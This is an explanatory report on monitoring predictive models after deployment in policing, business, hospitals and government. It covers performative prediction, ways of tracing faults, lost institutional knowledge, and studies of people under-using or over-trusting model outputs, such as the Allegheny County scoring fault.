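The leader of a predictive policing project in a large city said that the model's accuracy "just tanked" in the first four weeks of its trial. Its highest-risk predictions were good, but sending police to those places moved crime elsewhere. It was unclear whether offenders were responding to the patrols or the police had dealt with the easiest cases. Either way, acting on the predictions changed what the model had to predict, an effect called performative prediction. The team added data on which officers it had deployed and what they did, and re-evaluated the model every two to three weeks. The predictions began to improve at the third update.

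The deployment data were probably the more important part of this response. Without them, the model cannot distinguish a fall in burglary caused by a patrol from one that would have happened anyway, and frequent retraining might only make its predictions follow the latest displacement of crime. But the project leader gave no figures, and the team changed both the data and the retraining schedule, so it is unclear which change helped. Crime may also have settled into a new pattern on its own.

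### Adding facts that the data lack

In a national policing project, intelligence officers who used to draw patrol maps annotated the model's maps instead. An officer might know something about the offender behind a string of burglaries, or know that the local government had just changed all the locks in a building the model still rated as high risk. The officers presented their conclusions at a weekly meeting with patrol staff and managers.

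Annotation works well for recent, local facts. A model might need months of burglary data to reflect the effect of the new locks, while an officer who reads the local news can correct the map the same day. But officers can also add mistaken hunches. Veale and colleagues describe no comparison of the annotated maps with the originals, and such a comparison would be difficult because patrols affect the crime figures.

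The practice also spreads less easily than the software. A developer on another policing project said that when more precincts adopted its maps, the person assigned to check them was sometimes "not quite qualified enough".

A tax official had a similar worry about a large supplier that was offering models trained in other countries to a European country with fewer resources. The official thought the models would suit that country's tax problems poorly, and that its government seemed unprepared to pay for staff who could understand or adapt them. The official was predicting this failure and had not observed it, but it is a clear example of the portability trap.

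### What commercial teams record

Private companies have some of the same problems. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. They asked each group to describe real incidents and how staff had noticed them and found the cause. Only one group had an advanced monitoring system, while four were at an early stage and relied mainly on manual work.

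| What teams record | Example | Focus groups |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Share of cases predicted positive | 6 of 7 |
| Inputs as the model receives them | Share of missing values | 5 of 7 |
| Actions that follow the predictions | How often the system intervenes | 4 of 7 |
| Business outcomes | Share of visitors who buy something | 4 of 7 |
| Map of how data flow through the system | Which tables feed which inputs | 2 of 7 |
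| Rules for plausible values | A customer's age is between 0 and 120 | 2 of 7 |

Teams watch predictions most closely because a fault anywhere earlier in the system may change them. In six of the seven groups, the main faults were in the data, such as missing values or tables that had stopped updating. One team expected about 5 percent of its predictions to be positive, so a sudden rise to 20 percent would be a clear sign that either the population or the model had changed.

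Outcomes are harder to record because the system's own actions can hide what would have happened without them. One team therefore makes predictions for a small share of its traffic without acting on them. Other teams could not do this because of regulations or the harm that could come from leaving a real problem untreated.

### Tracing a fault to its source

After an alarm, staff usually work backwards from the predictions to the inputs and then to the original data. Leest and colleagues' proposal for causal maps divides this search into three questions. Staff first ask which team's part of the system changed, then which component within that part could be responsible. If they find no internal cause, they ask whether a real change in the world could explain the shift.

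The first question can be hard to answer because different teams own different parts of the system. One group spent two busy weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the company's data import. The software had recorded the change, but nothing automatically linked that record to the alarm. At another company, a faulty filter excluded a quarter of the data for several months before anyone noticed.

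A map of the data flow can make it much faster to find the cause of a problem. One team with such a map saw at once where its sample had shrunk, then checked the filters at that step and found the cause. Only two groups had these maps, which their software generated automatically. The maps showed how data was processed but not all the business rules that used the predictions, and one participant estimated that their company had about a hundred times as many rules as models.

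### Why teams struggle to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones

Most teams could easily detect a shift, even without elaborate statistical tests. But the figures "naturally go up or down", as one participant said, and the true outcomes often arrived too late to show whether the model had become less accurate.

Some teams compare groups of customers to narrow down the cause of a shift in predictions. A national holiday should affect one country more than others, while a fault in a shared input may affect every country at once. One team's predictions shifted in all customer groups, though in different ways, because of an outage in a system its model depended on. This reasoning can fail, since an event such as a pandemic also affects everyone.

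One team treats a change as important only if several signals move together, such as the share of missing values in an input and the distribution of predictions. This reduces false alarms, but it could miss a concept shift that leaves both unchanged. Teams also consult business analysts, who may know about a marketing campaign or a supply problem that the data don't record.

Retraining a model before anyone understands the shift can make it perform worse. One participant described brief events that strongly affected the training data. The retrained model adapted to the temporary pattern, in effect learning a new spurious correlation, and its performance fell when the pattern disappeared.

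Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health care organisation, tested more directly whether a shift mattered by running its model with and without a correction for it. The model predicted which chronically ill patients were likely to need hospital care, so that nurses could contact them first. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), Clalit's monitoring system detected a change in mid-2023 in the recorded values of lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme measured in blood tests. The team then ran this comparison on records from every third month between June 2023 and September 2024.

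The team concluded that the same kind of change could have affected the risk scores if it had occurred in a more important input, which implies that the input that did change mattered little. A simulation like this directly measures how far a faulty input moves the scores, and it doesn't require data on patient outcomes. But it works only if staff know how to correct the input, and it can't show whether the relation between the inputs and hospital admission has also changed.

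### Monitoring in hospitals

Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, found little organised monitoring. They interviewed 21 people, including clinicians, computer scientists, legal experts and specialists in clinical data systems. Most could describe a model that had failed, but people had noticed nearly all of these failures by chance or through improvised checks. Even large academic hospitals had no well-resourced plan for maintaining their models.

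One interviewee had worked at an institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. Nobody noticed until a researcher said the data made no sense. The fault was in the laboratory system, but any model that used those results would have received wrong inputs.

In ONC's survey, 79 percent of American hospitals with predictive AI said they had evaluated or monitored models after deployment. That seems to conflict with these findings, but a hospital could truthfully give that answer after one basic check. An informatics chief at a major medical centre told Owens and colleagues that about five years earlier nobody there had monitored anything, and that the first rule was to check each model at least once a year. If faults can begin at any time, an annual check will find them an average of six months after they start.

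The interviewees also disagreed about who should do the work. A machine learning researcher said it wasn't a researcher's job to make sure that deployment was going well. Others doubted that hospital IT departments could take it on, because those departments were already busy maintaining older software. One interviewee proposed copying the rules for American clinical laboratories, which must each appoint a director responsible for testing and oversight. This would at least clarify whom to call, though nobody has shown that it would help catch model faults earlier.

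### Knowledge that leaves with the staff

Many of these practices depend on a few people who know where the data came from and what it should look like. One public-sector modeller told Veale and colleagues about being called "the single point of failure for the entire force" by their manager. Several other modellers had recently changed jobs or were about to. An interviewee described the same problem in hospitals, saying that academic centres hire junior engineers because they can't afford senior ones, and that these engineers leave for better-paid jobs once trained.

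Companies also rely heavily on memory and informal contact. In five of the seven focus groups, staff judged whether outputs were correct partly from knowledge that nobody had turned into a written rule or automatic check. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", one participant told Leest et al. This can work well as long as those employees stay and remember to report what they see.

In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) studied a government project that developed a model to sort proposals by theme on Brazil's national participation platform, where citizens have submitted more than 60,000 proposals. The researchers used 43 documents covering 15 months to reconstruct 95 requirements and criteria that the team had applied. The team had formally recorded only 38 of them, and none of the 17 criteria for judging the project's success.

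The missing records concerned basic decisions about the model. The team took its themes from an existing government vocabulary, partly because managers knew it. An official criticised that vocabulary as the language of the administration and not of citizens, and nobody appears to have tested the themes with citizens. The team also set no minimum accuracy. Specialists looked at examples and asked whether the themes made sense, but nobody tested whether the model was useful to its intended users. If citizens began writing about new subjects, later staff would have no agreed standard for deciding whether the model had become worse.

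Ferreira was an engineer on the project, which gave the researchers unusual access but meant he was analysing decisions he had taken part in. The study covers one project and six interviewees, so the 40 percent figure may not apply elsewhere. But the findings suggest that a departing employee's handover notes would need to cover much more than code.

Veale and colleagues observed that the organisations considered their informal solutions effective, although nobody had shown this statistically. A practice can still be worth keeping without a trial if it takes little effort and its logic is clear, as with the officer who knew about the new locks. Untested practices such as deleting records or retraining every two weeks are riskier because they change the model for everyone.

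### When people ignore the model

Organisations often rely on the person who receives a prediction as the last check against errors, but that person may ignore good predictions as well as bad ones. A modeller at a justice ministry told Veale and colleagues that staff might use a model's output only when it agreed with their intuition. Reactions can also differ within one organisation. Police motorcyclists were happy to follow a model that sent them from one high-risk area to the next, while helicopter pilots disliked being told where to fly.

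In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly decided whether judges saw a risk score for each defendant awaiting trial. Liu, Raji and colleagues report that showing the score had a negligible overall effect on judges' decisions, and therefore little effect on what defendants did afterwards. They also describe a large pilot in which caseworkers mostly ignored a tool that recommended programmes for job seekers. Ignoring a model prevents harm from its errors but also removes its benefits.

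*From model failure to system harm* cites evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as they receive more. Having other staff screen the alerts reduces the number that reach doctors, but it can simply shift the work to those staff.

Staff can also work around a model without openly rejecting it. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months studying a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest, attending 55 meetings and conducting 20 interviews. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite this study as evidence that caseworkers sometimes change a model's inputs to get the result they want. Changing the inputs is worse for monitoring than openly overriding the model, because it hides the disagreement and leaves false data for training the next model.

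### When people trust the model too much

Experiments show that people often fail to correct a model when its errors increase. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, recruited 1,296 online workers for each of three tasks. In two tasks, participants predicted whether defendants would break the law or the terms of their release. In the third, they identified people's professions from short biographies. Each participant judged ten cases like the model's training data and ten from a different distribution, such as younger defendants when the model had been trained on older ones.

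The table shows the accuracy of the model and of participants who received no help from it.

| Task | Model, familiar cases | People, familiar cases | Model, shifted cases | People, shifted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants, first dataset | 68.4% | 60.9% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Defendants, second dataset | 65.5% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Professions | 84.1% | 63.5% | 76.6% | 68.4% |

On familiar cases, people with the model's help did worse than the model alone in all three tasks. On shifted cases, they did about as well as the model for defendants but still worse for professions. The gap narrowed for defendants mainly because the model had become less accurate. Participants' unaided accuracy on defendants also fell by about 5 percentage points.

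Participants did not consistently become more sceptical of the model on unfamiliar cases. After the shift, they accepted its wrong predictions about defendants less often but agreed with its predictions about professions more often. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) cites an experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin in which people relied more on a model for out-of-distribution cases, where it performed worse.

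Liu, Lai and Tan gave some participants interactive explanations, which let them change a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and see how the model's prediction changed. In the defendant tasks, these participants were more likely to find the model's help useful, but their decisions were no more accurate. An additional study suggested that the explanations led people to focus more on characteristics such as age and race.

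Professional expertise may not protect people from wrong AI advice. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites earlier experiments in which such advice made clinical decisions significantly worse. In one comparison, experts rated the advice lower in quality than non-experts did, but made about as many errors when it was wrong.

Warning users that a case is unfamiliar may help. In a user study reported in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), participants trusted health predictions with low confidence scores less and were less willing to act on them. This shows that people respond to such a score, but not that they make better decisions. A poor detector could lead them to distrust correct predictions or trust wrong ones.

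People also need to know how often the model's warnings are correct. The police modeller's system for predicting road collisions seemed almost 100 percent accurate because very few of its 40 million records involved a crash, but only 20 percent of its warnings were correct. The high accuracy figure impressed managers. The modeller found that they best understood the 20 percent figure as a one-in-five chance of an accident at a given place the next day.

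### When reviewers catch the error

The online workers in these experiments knew only the few facts about a defendant shown on the screen. Human review is more likely to work when the reviewer has information the model lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied such a setting in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers decide whether to investigate calls about possible child abuse or neglect. Starting in August 2016, a model gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. A software fault sometimes replaced information about the family with zeros, so some calls received the wrong score.

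The workers often made the right decision despite the fault. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15 percent in the second. These offers are useful evidence because they don't depend only on the model's corrected scores, though they cover only the families the county investigated.

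Workers were less successful at disregarding scores that were too high. If the model predicted a very high risk that a child would have to leave home, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Workers investigated 66 percent of all flagged calls and 57 percent of those flagged in error.

The workers probably did well partly because they had heard the call, could look up the correct family records, and had experience making these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired after the model's introduction would do as well. The error was also easier for people to catch because the correct information was available elsewhere. If the same family history had come to indicate a different level of risk, the workers' experience might have been as out of date as the model.

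The workers corrected individual decisions but apparently did not discover the common fault behind them. Nurses can face the same difficulty. One interviewee in Owens and colleagues' study imagined a tool that works badly for middle-aged Muslim women at a hospital that treats few of them. Several nurses might each see one failure, months apart, and dismiss it as a one-off. A shared log of overrides, with the reason for each, would let someone compare these cases and look for a common cause.
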